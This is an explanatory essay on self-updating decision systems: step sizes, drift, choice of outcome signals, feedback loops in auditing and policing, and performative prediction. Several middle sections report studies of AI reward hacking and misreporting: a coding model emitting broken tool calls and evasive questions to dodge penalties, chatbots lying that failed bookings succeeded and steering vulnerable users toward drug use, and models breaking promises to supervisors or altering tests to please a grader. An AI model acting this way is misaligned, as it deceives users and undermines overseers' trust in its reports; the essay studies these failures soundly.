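# Algorithms that adjust themselves from outcomes: limits on updates, reporting and periodic human review

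## How a system adjusts itself from outcomes

An adaptive system is a decision system that changes its own decision rule after release. It makes decisions, someone records the outcomes, and the system uses those records to adjust the rule. Such systems can choose which tax returns to audit, forecast how many beds a hospital will need, or shape a chatbot's replies. A locked system keeps the rule it had at release until people replace it.

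The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result whenever it receives the same input, while an adaptive algorithm may give a different result after a change. The paper splits adaptation into two stages. The algorithm first learns how it should change, and then the new version goes into use. Any test or human check has to happen between these stages, and a fully automated process may leave very little time for one.

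A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a week, of which 400 contain errors, and its staff have time to check 500. A scoring program gives each claim a risk score using weights, which are numbers that set how much each feature of a claim, such as a recent change of address, raises or lowers the score. The staff check the 500 claims with the highest scores and find 100 errors, while the other 300 go through. The score is useful, since one in five checked claims has an error, compared with about one in 32 of the rest, but the office knows about only the 100 errors it found.

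Five nights a week, the program takes in the day's results, about 100 checks, 20 of which found errors, and changes its weights. Each recorded result is an outcome signal, and each night's change to the decision rule is an update. In the morning, the program uses the new weights to score new claims, so a slightly different set ranks highest. The staff check those claims, and the results go into the next update.

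### The update rule

Most updating, however elaborate the software, comes down to one line of arithmetic:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (observed value − old estimate)

Suppose the office estimates that 20% of housing claims contain an error, and a new batch of checked housing claims shows 40%. A step size of 0.5 moves the estimate by half of the 20-point gap, to 30%. A step size of 0.05 moves it by a twentieth of the gap, to 21%. At 0 the estimate never moves, and at 1 the latest batch's error rate replaces it entirely. The step size is also called the "learning rate" in machine learning, the "smoothing constant" in forecasting and the "gain" in signal processing (George and Powell, 2006, *Adaptive stepsizes for recursive estimation with applications in approximate dynamic programming*).

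The better answer, 30% or 21%, depends on why the batch showed 40%. If the batch held only five claims and two were wrong, chance is a good explanation, because a true error rate of 20% produces two or more errors in five claims about a quarter of the time. If it held 100 claims and 40 were wrong, something has almost certainly changed.

A large step size lets the estimate follow real changes faster, but it also makes the estimate vary more with noise. If the true rate jumps to 40% and stays there, a step size of 0.5 brings the estimate to 39.4% after a week of five updates. A step size of 0.05 brings it only to 24.5% in that time and takes nearly three weeks to get it halfway to 40%. If the true rate doesn't change, the spread of the estimate is about 58% of the spread of the batches themselves with a step size of 0.5, and about 16% with 0.05.

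For a quantity that stays put, George and Powell show that the best step size is 1/n for the nth observation, which makes the estimate a plain average of everything so far. By the hundredth batch, though, the step size is down to 0.01 and the estimate barely responds to anything. For a quantity that moves they derive

step size = 1 − σ² / ((1 + λ)σ² + β²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in one observation, λσ² is the variance that noise has already left in the old estimate, and β is the distance between the truth and the old estimate's average value. With no noise the step size is 1. With batches of five claims, and an estimate that has built up at a step size of 0.05, the formula gives roughly 0.5 if the true rate has really jumped from 20% to 40%, and about 0.025 if it has not moved.

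Nobody at the office knows β. George and Powell estimate it by smoothing past prediction errors. They also review older rules of thumb. One from 1958 cuts the step size when successive errors point in opposite directions, because alternating errors suggest noise, and leaves it unchanged when they point the same way. Another rule overreacts to short runs of errors in one direction. Every formula still involves a guess about whether the last few batches are a trend.

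A scoring model has many weights, and the same rule updates all of them. In logistic regression, a standard scoring method, each checked claim changes each weight by the step size × (outcome − predicted risk) × the value of the feature. If the program gave a claim a 30% risk and staff find an error, the outcome is 1 and the difference is 0.7. With a step size of 0.05, the weight on "recent change of address" rises by 0.035 if the claimant had moved. Every other claimant who has just moved then scores a little higher the next day.

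### Four forms of learning

In scheduled retraining, a team refits the model on recent data at fixed intervals and replaces the old version with the new one. How often to retrain depends partly on money. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) add the cost of the current model's mistakes to the cost of each retraining and look for the schedule with the lowest total. If a new version cost the benefits office as much as 100 missed errors, it would have to catch at least 100 more errors than the old one before it was replaced. Regol and colleagues also warn that teams often retrain when an alarm detects changed data, but these alarms tend to go off far too often when retraining is expensive.

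Online learning updates the model after each case. The system adjusts the weights when an outcome arrives and can then discard the case, which saves storage and lets it respond within minutes. The benefits office's system works similarly, but it applies each day's outcomes together overnight. Updating after each case leaves no natural pause for testing a finished version, so the builders have to create one.

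A bandit method chooses its actions partly to learn. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler with several machines must divide the coins between the one that has paid best so far and others whose payout is still uncertain. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to the choice of US tax audits. Each tax return is an arm to pull, and the reward is the adjustment that the audit finds. In the simplest method tested, the program picks a return at random with a small probability and otherwise picks the one with the highest predicted adjustment. On audit data from 2006 to 2014, always picking the highest prediction did well on revenue but gave a badly biased estimate of misreporting among taxpayers as a whole. Even a little random selection greatly reduced that bias. The benefits office uses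 all 500 checks on the highest scores, so it chooses none of them in order to learn.

Reinforcement learning extends the idea to chains of actions, where the reward may come several steps after the choice that led to it. In consumer products the reward often comes from user behaviour, such as a click, a rating or a purchase. Chatbot users mostly reply in words, and *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that standard reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward and cannot use such text directly. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way around this, which compares the model's original reply with how it would have replied after seeing the user's next message, and trains the model on the difference. Training on real conversations this way improved instruction-following on standard benchmarks without harming other abilities.

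Retraining, online learning and reinforcement learning usually change a model's weights. A bandit method may do the same, or may only keep a running average of the reward for each action. But a system can adjust itself by changing much less. *Learning from drops*, a 2026 review of blood tests for cancer, describes increasingly extensive updates to risk models. The smallest changes only the intercept, a constant that raises or lowers all predicted risks together. The next also changes how widely the predictions spread, and larger updates change the weights on individual features. A new intercept wouldn't change which claims the benefits office checks, since the same 500 would still rank highest. It would matter if the office checked every claim above a fixed threshold, such as a 30% risk. Moving that threshold is also an update, though it changes no weights.

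Systems that use language models to carry out tasks have more parts that can change. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists the model, its instructions and memory, its tools, and the architecture that connects them. *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts published methods by whether they change the model's weights. SEAL does, while Memento-Skills and MAGE leave the weights fixed and build up stored skills and experience. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) caution in *Proactive Service Agents* that refreshing a memory is different from making a controlled update to the policy that decides when to act. The distinction is fair, but a system with frozen weights and a growing memory can still answer the same request differently next month, so it is not locked by the FDA's definition, even if its maker never retrains the model.

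### Drift, and the case for letting a system change

People let systems adjust themselves mainly because the world changes. Such change is usually called drift, though the word also has a second meaning. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) divides it into data drift, a change in P(x), the mix of cases x that arrive, and concept drift, a change in P(y | x), the chance of outcome y for a given case. A benefits office has data drift if more self-employed people claim, and concept drift if a redesigned form makes a once harmless answer a common mistake. Usage varies, and *CaDrift* (2026) calls both "concept drift". It also distinguishes sudden, gradual and recurring change. Recurring change is a problem for a system that learns quickly, because the system may adapt to December's cases and then have to unlearn those adjustments.

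The other meaning of drift is change in the system's own behaviour. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses the word for language-model agents that get worse over long runs of work. Its figures, including a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, come from a simulation, so they are weak evidence of how often agents drift in real use. A system's behaviour can also change because an outside supplier has replaced the underlying model. It is useful to distinguish drift in the world from drift in the system, because an adaptive system is meant to drift as the world changes.

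There is good evidence that locked models get worse over time. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets from hospitals, airlines, finance and weather. They trained the models on one year of data and tested them on later periods. Quality fell over time in 91% of the 128 pairs, even though they had picked datasets without abrupt changes. Some models stayed reliable for years. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after about a year while a simple linear model stayed accurate.

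Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in practice in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*. They replayed five years of visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia, which admits about 38 children a day from its emergency department, and forecast each day's admissions. The frozen model's average daily error grew from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024. With weekly retraining, the 2024 error was about 1.8 beds. The frozen model's ability to rank children by risk fell much less, from 0.852 to 0.799 on the usual scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

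Not every model needs updating. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) applied a 2015 score, unchanged, to four later US surveys. The score's ranking performance stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 through 2023, although it overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys. Updating does not always fix a model, either. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a 2025 study of three surgical risk models over ten years, updates stabilized the predicted risks of two without restoring their accuracy.

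There is a strong case for updating, but a weaker one for letting a system adjust itself every night. In Perth, monthly retraining did about as well as weekly, with an average error over the five years of 2.73 beds compared with 2.57. That hospital also learns the outcome for every child, whereas the benefits office learns it only for claims it chose to check, so its past decisions distort its data. A faster cycle makes more sense where conditions change quickly, for instance where fraudsters change tactics within days. Medicine has mostly stayed with the slower option. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the US market were locked.

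### Excessive updates and narrow updates

An excessive update changes the decision rule more than the evidence warrants. A narrow update, whatever its size, draws on only a few cases or on a single group, source or measure. The two faults often occur together, but either can occur alone.

Updates can be excessive even when they are based on broad evidence. For example, a postal strike might delay documents for a week and double the error rate in every type of claim and every district. With a step size of 0.5, five nightly updates would move every estimate 97% of the way to the strike-week rate, which would be wrong by the following week.

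Suppose one district's fraud team supplies all of a night's results on housing claims, and 40% of them show errors. With a step size of 0.05, the estimate rises from 20% to 21%. No sensible limit on the size of an update would prevent that, but the higher estimate applies to all housing claimants, including those in districts where nobody checked any claims. If the same team remains the only source for four weeks, the estimate reaches about 33% without moving more than one point in a night.

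Chatbots have the same problem of deciding how widely to apply feedback. A user's request for a blunter tone in code reviews is not a reason to be blunt with someone who is grieving. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) starts from the observation that one user's message may support several changes, each under different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

Ma and colleagues measured the combined effect of these faults. They gave each updating method as few as 250 new survey records, which would include about 25 reported suicide attempts at the surveys' overall rate. Refitting every weight on 250 records lowered the ranking measure by 0.036 to 0.043 compared with leaving the score unchanged. Changing only the intercept, a single number, beat the full refit in all 50 paired runs with the same records, but it needed more data to be dependable. It met the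 researchers' standard for accurate probabilities in 76% to 88% of runs with 1,000 records and in 92% to 100% with 2,000.

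## Choosing the outcomes the system learns from

The outcome signal supplies the observed value in the update rule, and the estimate moves towards that value whether or not it is the right thing to measure. A small step size only delays this. If the benefits office's staff record overpayments as errors but never record underpayments, the program will learn to pass over claimants whom the office owes money.

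It helps to judge a candidate signal by whether it measures what people want from the system, how late it arrives, who supplies it, and whether the system can raise the signal without performing better.

### What a signal measures, and when it arrives

A well-known failure on the first question comes from US health care. Health systems wanted to offer extra care to the patients with the greatest medical need, but their scoring tools predicted future medical spending. As *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) recounts, Black patients were less likely to get the extra care than white patients with the same need. In a guide quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the researchers who found this say that, in their experience, algorithms "aimed at the wrong target" are far more common than algorithms that aim at the right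 target but miss it for some groups. They add that a biased target makes a biased algorithm, whatever inputs it uses. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* qualifies this by comparing a cost model that uses every available input with one that uses only current health. It concludes that when a proxy is the only outcome on record, dropping inputs can make a tool both fairer and more accurate.

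A signal that usually accompanies the desired outcome can still mislead a system. Medical statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews the conditions under which it can occur. Suppose the benefits office sends 500 query letters a week and counts each withdrawn claim as a sign of an error. Among confident claimants, 20% of claims are wrong, and people withdraw half of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. If all the letters go to this group, people withdraw 70 claims, of which 50 are wrong. Among anxious claimants, only 10% of claims are wrong, but people withdraw 60% of the wrong claims and 40% of the correct ones. If all the letters go to them instead, people withdraw 210 claims, of which 30 are wrong. In both groups, people are more likely to withdraw a wrong claim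 than a correct one. But because anxious claimants withdraw three times as many claims, a program that learns from withdrawals will send its letters to them, even though this stops fewer errors.

Outcomes may also arrive after decisions are due. Customer retention, for example, may take 30, 60 or 90 days to mature, as *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes. If a claimant's appeal takes 60 days, the result reaches the benefits office about 43 updates after the decision it concerns. A late outcome may also result from many decisions. In the exercise program of *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), 12 decisions in a week share one weekly outcome, so the system has to work out which of them contributed to it.

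The people who supply a signal also disagree with each other. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its social chatbots over 15 versions, partly by training a scoring model on people's choices between two replies. Three people judged each pair. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised the scoring model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%, but accuracy measured against the choice of one randomly picked judge stayed at 59.0%. A scoring model trained on single judgments did just as well on the agreed pairs. Random disagreement can hide progress in a test, but it largely averages out during learning, unlike a bias that all the judges share.

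The last question has a simple mathematical form. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides the answers that an automatic checker accepts into correct ones, with probability p_G, and "hacks" that pass without being correct, with probability p_H. The reward depends only on the sum:

reward = p_G + p_H

If correct answers fall from 60% to 55% while hacks that earn the same reward rise from 5% to 20%, the total reward rises from 65% to 75%. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the reward alone doesn't distinguish it from progress.

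### Confirmed results, ratings and behavioural traces

Most outcome signals are confirmed results, user ratings or traces of what people did.

| | Confirmed results | User ratings | Behavioural traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Staff find an error in a claim | Thumbs-up on a reply | User keeps the suggested code |
| What it measures | The result itself, if the record covers every kind that matters | How the user felt about the reply | An action whose reason someone has to guess |
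| Usual delay | Hours to months | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to weeks |
| Who supplies it | Staff, experts or an automatic test | Users who choose to rate | Nearly all users, often without noticing |
| How a system can raise it without doing better | Picking easy cases, exploiting a weak test | Flattery, hiding bad news | Acting only when success is nearly certain |

Confirmed results are usually the best of these, but a program can learn more from some than from others. *Learning on the Job* (2026) distinguishes a bare sign-off, such as a customer confirming that a problem is solved, from feedback that supplies the right answer, such as an expert review. The benefits office's program would learn more from "Claimant entered monthly income as weekly" than from "Error found", which is only a sign-off. A program that learns only from the number of confirmed errors may also fill its 500 checks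 with trivial errors that are easy to find.

Ratings are fast and cheap to collect, but Nie and colleagues found them unsuitable for direct optimization. Users tended not to rate clarifying questions and to save their thumbs-up for the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up scored long answers above questions. Users also gave thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where thanks and compliments are common, so the model learned to score flattery highly. (OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025 for a similar fault.) The share of thumbs-up also varied with what people used the chatbot for, so a scoring model could predict ratings well by identifying the type of use instead of the quality of the reply.

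When a system learns from user behaviour, someone has to decide what each action means. A person who reads an AI-written search summary and leaves may be satisfied or may have given up. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) identifies the actions that would most distort the overall judgment if misinterpreted, and rewards a model for interpreting them correctly.

Behavioural measures also improve when a system becomes more selective. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of its reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, which is positive only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer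 suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted only about 1% more suggestions than before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Fewer interruptions may well be worth having, but the acceptance rate alone greatly overstates the gain in useful suggestions.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company updates the model as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the editor records how users respond to the current version over billions of tokens (fragments of text). Cursor turns those responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, runs coding tests to check for serious regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good.

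The usual alternative is to train a coding model in simulated environments. These can reproduce the programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. Speed matters because each update should use data from the version of the model it is changing. The team warns that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor's post doesn't include starting rates or margins of error. The improvements are modest. If 80% of edits had stayed before, a relative gain of 2.28% would raise that to about 82%. The first two measures are also based on user responses,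 the same kind of evidence the model trains on, so an independent check of the code would be more convincing.

The same post reports two ways in which the model learned to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, as most engineers would, because a malformed record looks like noise. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a hard task has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken tool call avoids any penalty because the example is discarded. Training therefore led the model to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call now earns −1, so an honest attempt is the better choice again.

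The other fault was harder to see because the behaviour it produced was often right. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, and a clarifying question contains no edit, so it could not earn a penalty for bad code. Composer began to ask questions when an edit was risky. Programmers want a question when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't distinguish useful questions from evasive ones. The incentive never reversed, because even after the user answered, another question could score better than a risky edit. Without a change to the reward, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and adjusted the reward function until the rate stabilized, though it has not published the new formula.

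### Whether real users catch the gaming

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that learning from real use makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users complain or undo the edit because they have work to finish, so each attempted hack gives developers something like a bug report.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, compares signals for training coding models by cost, how much of the user's intent they capture, and how well they resist gaming. Automatic tests are cheap but capture only a small part of what the user wants, models can exploit AI judges, and experts cannot review enough work. The team considers users the most faithful judges, because the intent is theirs, and relatively hard to fool, because they judge by usefulness.

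Cursor's two examples support the argument less well. Its team spotted the surplus of questions by watching the editing rate, and the post mentions no user complaint that exposed either fault. A programmer who gets a polite question has little reason to complain. The argument also holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", and both faults arose because it did not. I expect the argument to hold best where failure is quick and visible, as when code won't run, and to be much weaker for a security hole that nobody finds for a year.

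The argument fails altogether when the gaming pleases the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. The conversations had about 128,000 different openings and covered therapy-like talk, travel booking, advice about risky actions and political questions. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and an update made highly rated behaviour more likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

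In the booking conversations, the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. By the time a real traveller found out that the booking had failed, the good rating would already be in the training data.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Those users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognize them and encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This was the best way to raise the reward, because both groups gave good ratings to the responses they received. Complaints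 would not expose the problem, since the users who were harmed rated the model well. Someone who read 100 conversations at random would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before each update often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, which was a subtler fault. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and with 2% of users vulnerable they showed no difference from the original model.

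The users were simulated, and the researchers concede that the setup for advice about risky actions was unrealistic. The models were small by today's standards, although the effect also appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments are good evidence that models can learn through training to find vulnerable users if they exist, but they don't show how many real users would reward such treatment. Flattery also has sources other than user feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced it through every training stage of three open model families and found that it arose mainly before any training on preferences.

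### Learning to follow the scorer

A model may also learn to do whatever its scorer rewards, which is more general than learning a particular trick. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the scorer rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish a model that follows what its grader rewards from one that follows what its developer wants. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. One set said that the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work, rewarded completed tasks above all, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Neither set included examples of a model acting on these preferences.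 The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it.

They applied this to versions saved early and late in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For the late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The model also became more sensitive to the grader on matters of coding style, where neither choice is better, while its preferences between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little.

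Two further models had learned to cheat on coding tasks by altering the tests. One, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for its original.

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and training on invented documents could have changed the models in other ways. The run also took place before release, so it doesn't show an adaptive system failing in use. The evidence still matters to anyone who plans to correct such a system by improving its reward. Højmark and colleagues expect that a model of this kind may learn what gets a high score under the new reward without adopting the aim behind it, and then behave differently when it isn't being scored.

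### Combining, waiting and counting what is missing

Using several signals helps most when they fail in different ways. The scoring model rated the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. In the live test, users' engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a wide gap between the two scores, or any score above 65%, as a warning of overfitting. They use predicted thumbs-up and continued chatting only to help choose training examples.

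How the system got its result is also a useful signal. *The Verification Horizon* reports that with an added check on task quality and monitoring of the model's actions during training, the share of coding tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The benefits office could train its system on confirmed errors and keep successful appeals out of training, so that the appeals provide an independent measure of whether its decisions are getting better.

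Combining signals into one score requires deciding how much weight to give each. In a refund simulation in *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026), one rule had a total weighted loss of 2,709 and another had 2,916, a difference that could have been due to chance. The rule with the lower loss issued 205 wrong refunds, and the other issued 105. Which rule is better depends on how heavily a wrong refund counts, and people should set that weight before the system starts learning from the score.

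When outcomes take a long time to appear, a common method is to use a surrogate index, which uses past data to predict the long-term result from early signs. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) lists two assumptions behind this method: the change being tested must affect the long-term result only through the early signs, and the relationship between the two must be the same in the new data as in the old. Gaming breaks the first assumption because it improves the early signs without improving the result. An industry review, *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), recommends running at least a few long experiments to check the index, and concludes that nothing replaces long experiments.

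Late and incomplete outcomes can still be worth learning from. In the refund simulation, about half of the outcomes arrived in time. Learning from those outcomes cut the weighted loss by 38.5% when the system's starting estimates were out of date, but increased it slightly when the estimates were already right. So a system can use early signs for small, provisional updates and correct them as the real results come in, but it gains little from this where conditions are stable.

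The system also needs a value for missing outcomes. Suppose the benefits office checks 100 claims that depend on a landlord's reply and finds 10 errors and 30 correct claims, while 60 landlords never answer. If the program drops those 60, it learns an error rate of 25%, when the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. Recording "unresolved" as an outcome, with a penalty for the staff time used, makes the program account for the time spent on such checks.

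The same applies when a system does nothing. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes an assistant that offers help unprompted and learns from whether users accept it. If it learns only from the offers it makes, it can learn to make fewer of them, and then it also receives less feedback. Its designers therefore give silence a negative score when what the user does next suggests that help would have been welcome. They acknowledge that this is a guess, which later responses have to correct. Too high a penalty would make the assistant interrupt constantly. A penalty would also not give the benefits office the outcomes of the 9,500 claims a week that it never checks.

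## Feedback loops between decisions and data

The program's scores determine which claims staff at the benefits office check, so the 9,500 unchecked claims are not a random sample. The results of the checks then change the scores. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it learns from next.

### Selective feedback

One kind of loop comes from selective feedback, where people see the outcome of a case only if the system chose it. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them, and an employer learns whether applicants work well only if it hires them. At the benefits office, a program that treated the checked claims as typical would predict 2,000 errors a week instead of 400.

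Selective feedback also makes some mistakes last longer than others. If the program scores seasonal workers too high, staff check their claims and find few errors, and the next update lowers the score. If it scores them too low, staff don't check their claims, so the program gets no outcomes that could correct the score, however often it updates.

The loop can also exaggerate a real difference. For example, a simpler office might have two districts, North and South, where 5% and 4% of claims contain errors. Staff pick claims at random within each district, so their checks find errors at those rates. The office starts with 250 checks in each district, then divides each later round's 500 checks in proportion to the number of errors found in each district in the previous round.

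The first 500 checks, split evenly between the districts, find an average of 12.5 errors in North and 10 in South. The next 500 are divided in proportion to the errors found, so North gets 278 and South gets 222. Those checks find 13.9 and 8.9 errors, and North's share rises again, although neither district's error rate has changed. The ratio of North's checks to South's grows by a factor of 1.25 each round, reaching 1.25ⁿ after n rounds. This happens because the number of errors found depends on how often staff check claims as well as how often claims are wrong. Dividing the errors found by the number of checks corrects for this and keeps the split at 5 to 4, the ratio of the districts' error rates.

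| Rounds completed | Checks in North and South, allocated by errors found | Checks in North and South, allocated by errors found per check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 and 250 | 250 and 250 |
| 1 | 278 and 222 | 278 and 222 |
| 5 | 377 and 123 | 278 and 222 |
| 10 | 452 and 48 | 278 and 222 |
| 20 | 494 and 6 | 278 and 222 |

These figures are averages. The second split would vary from round to round, and in roughly three rounds out of ten chance would make South look worse than North, but the effect would not compound. Under the first rule, one chance result can become permanent. With 48 checks, there is about a one in seven chance that a round finds no errors in South. South then gets no checks in the next round, so no error can be found there again.

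The office might not notice the problem, because its results would improve. It found 22.5 errors in the first round and would find about 24.5 after ten, since more of its checks would be in the district with more errors. But staff would check North nine times as often as South because of a one-percentage-point difference in error rates.

### The policing model

The best-known analysis of such loops concerns software that directs police patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents recorded crime in two areas by the proportions of red and black balls in an urn. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching area, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

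If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value, and the odds of each value depend only on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, the share is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0% and 100%, so the police never learn that the areas are alike. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the share of patrols sent to the area with the 11% rate is certain to approach 100%.

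The urn approaches that result very slowly because it keeps every ball. Starting from an even split, the number of balls for the 10% area has to grow about a thousandfold before the other colour outnumbers it two to one. The benefits office's rule moves much faster because it uses only the last round's errors. Discarding old data helps a system keep up with changing conditions, but it also speeds up this kind of loop.

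Ensign and colleagues then used the urn model to simulate patrols in two areas of Oakland, California, based on estimates of actual drug use, and removed 1% of the balls each round. According to the estimates, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model sent all of them there. The researchers also ran the prediction model of PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks. During 300 simulated years, its allocations varied widely and did not settle at the right share.

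Residents' crime reports don't depend on where the officer went, so they weaken the feedback loop. If the office's two districts had an equally weighted source of this kind, the urn formula would put 58% of checks in North, compared with the correct share of 56%. This assumes that people report at the true rate everywhere.

The proposed correction is to draw a second ball after each discovery and add the new ball only if the two colours differ. The chances of adding a ball then become:

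area A: share of A × crime rate in A × share of B

area B: share of B × crime rate in B × share of A

The shares are the same in both lines, so the urn grows in proportion to the crime rates alone. In practice, if police spend 90% of their time in one area, the software discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. With the corrected data, PredPol's predictions stayed around the right ratio, though they were still noisy. However, with a 90–10 split and equal crime rates, the software discards 82% of all discoveries. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail otherwise.

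*Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) describes a similar loop in Chicago. A list of people considered at risk used data on police contacts and gave priority to people with more of them, whom officers then sought out. One man with no criminal record was on the list because he had been injured in a drive-by shooting. The case shows that such loops occur outside simulations, but it does not show how much extra policing this one caused.

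### When predictions change the outcome

Decisions can change the outcomes themselves, as well as which outcomes people see. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and analyse what happens when someone keeps retraining the model that makes them.

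Suppose the benefits office sends longer forms when the predicted risk is higher, and longer forms cause mistakes. Without them, 4% of claims would contain errors, and each point of predicted risk adds 0.2 points:

error rate = 4% + 0.2 × predicted risk

The program starts by predicting 4%, and the error rate turns out to be 4.8%. It retrains and predicts 4.8%, and the rate becomes 4.96%. The prediction and the rate converge at 5%, where retraining no longer changes the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point. Let θ be the model's weights and D(θ) the data that appear once the model is in use. Then θ is stable when no other weights would have a lower average loss (a measure of prediction error) on D(θ).

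They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the population, meaning how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. It is 0.2 in the example.
- β limits how strongly a change in the data can pull on the weights. More exactly, it limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the weights change.
- γ measures how strongly the loss resists that pull. It is the least curvature of the loss around its lowest point.

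Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero. With squared error, β and γ are equal, so the distance shrinks if ε is below 1. In the example, each retraining cuts the remaining gap to a fifth, from 1 point to 0.2 and then 0.04. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the error rate, the predictions would rise with every retraining.

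Retraining can also go back and forth forever when people react abruptly to predictions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app after a concert. The app predicts that a side road will be fastest, so many drivers take that road and jam it. If the app then sends everyone back to the main road, that road jams instead.

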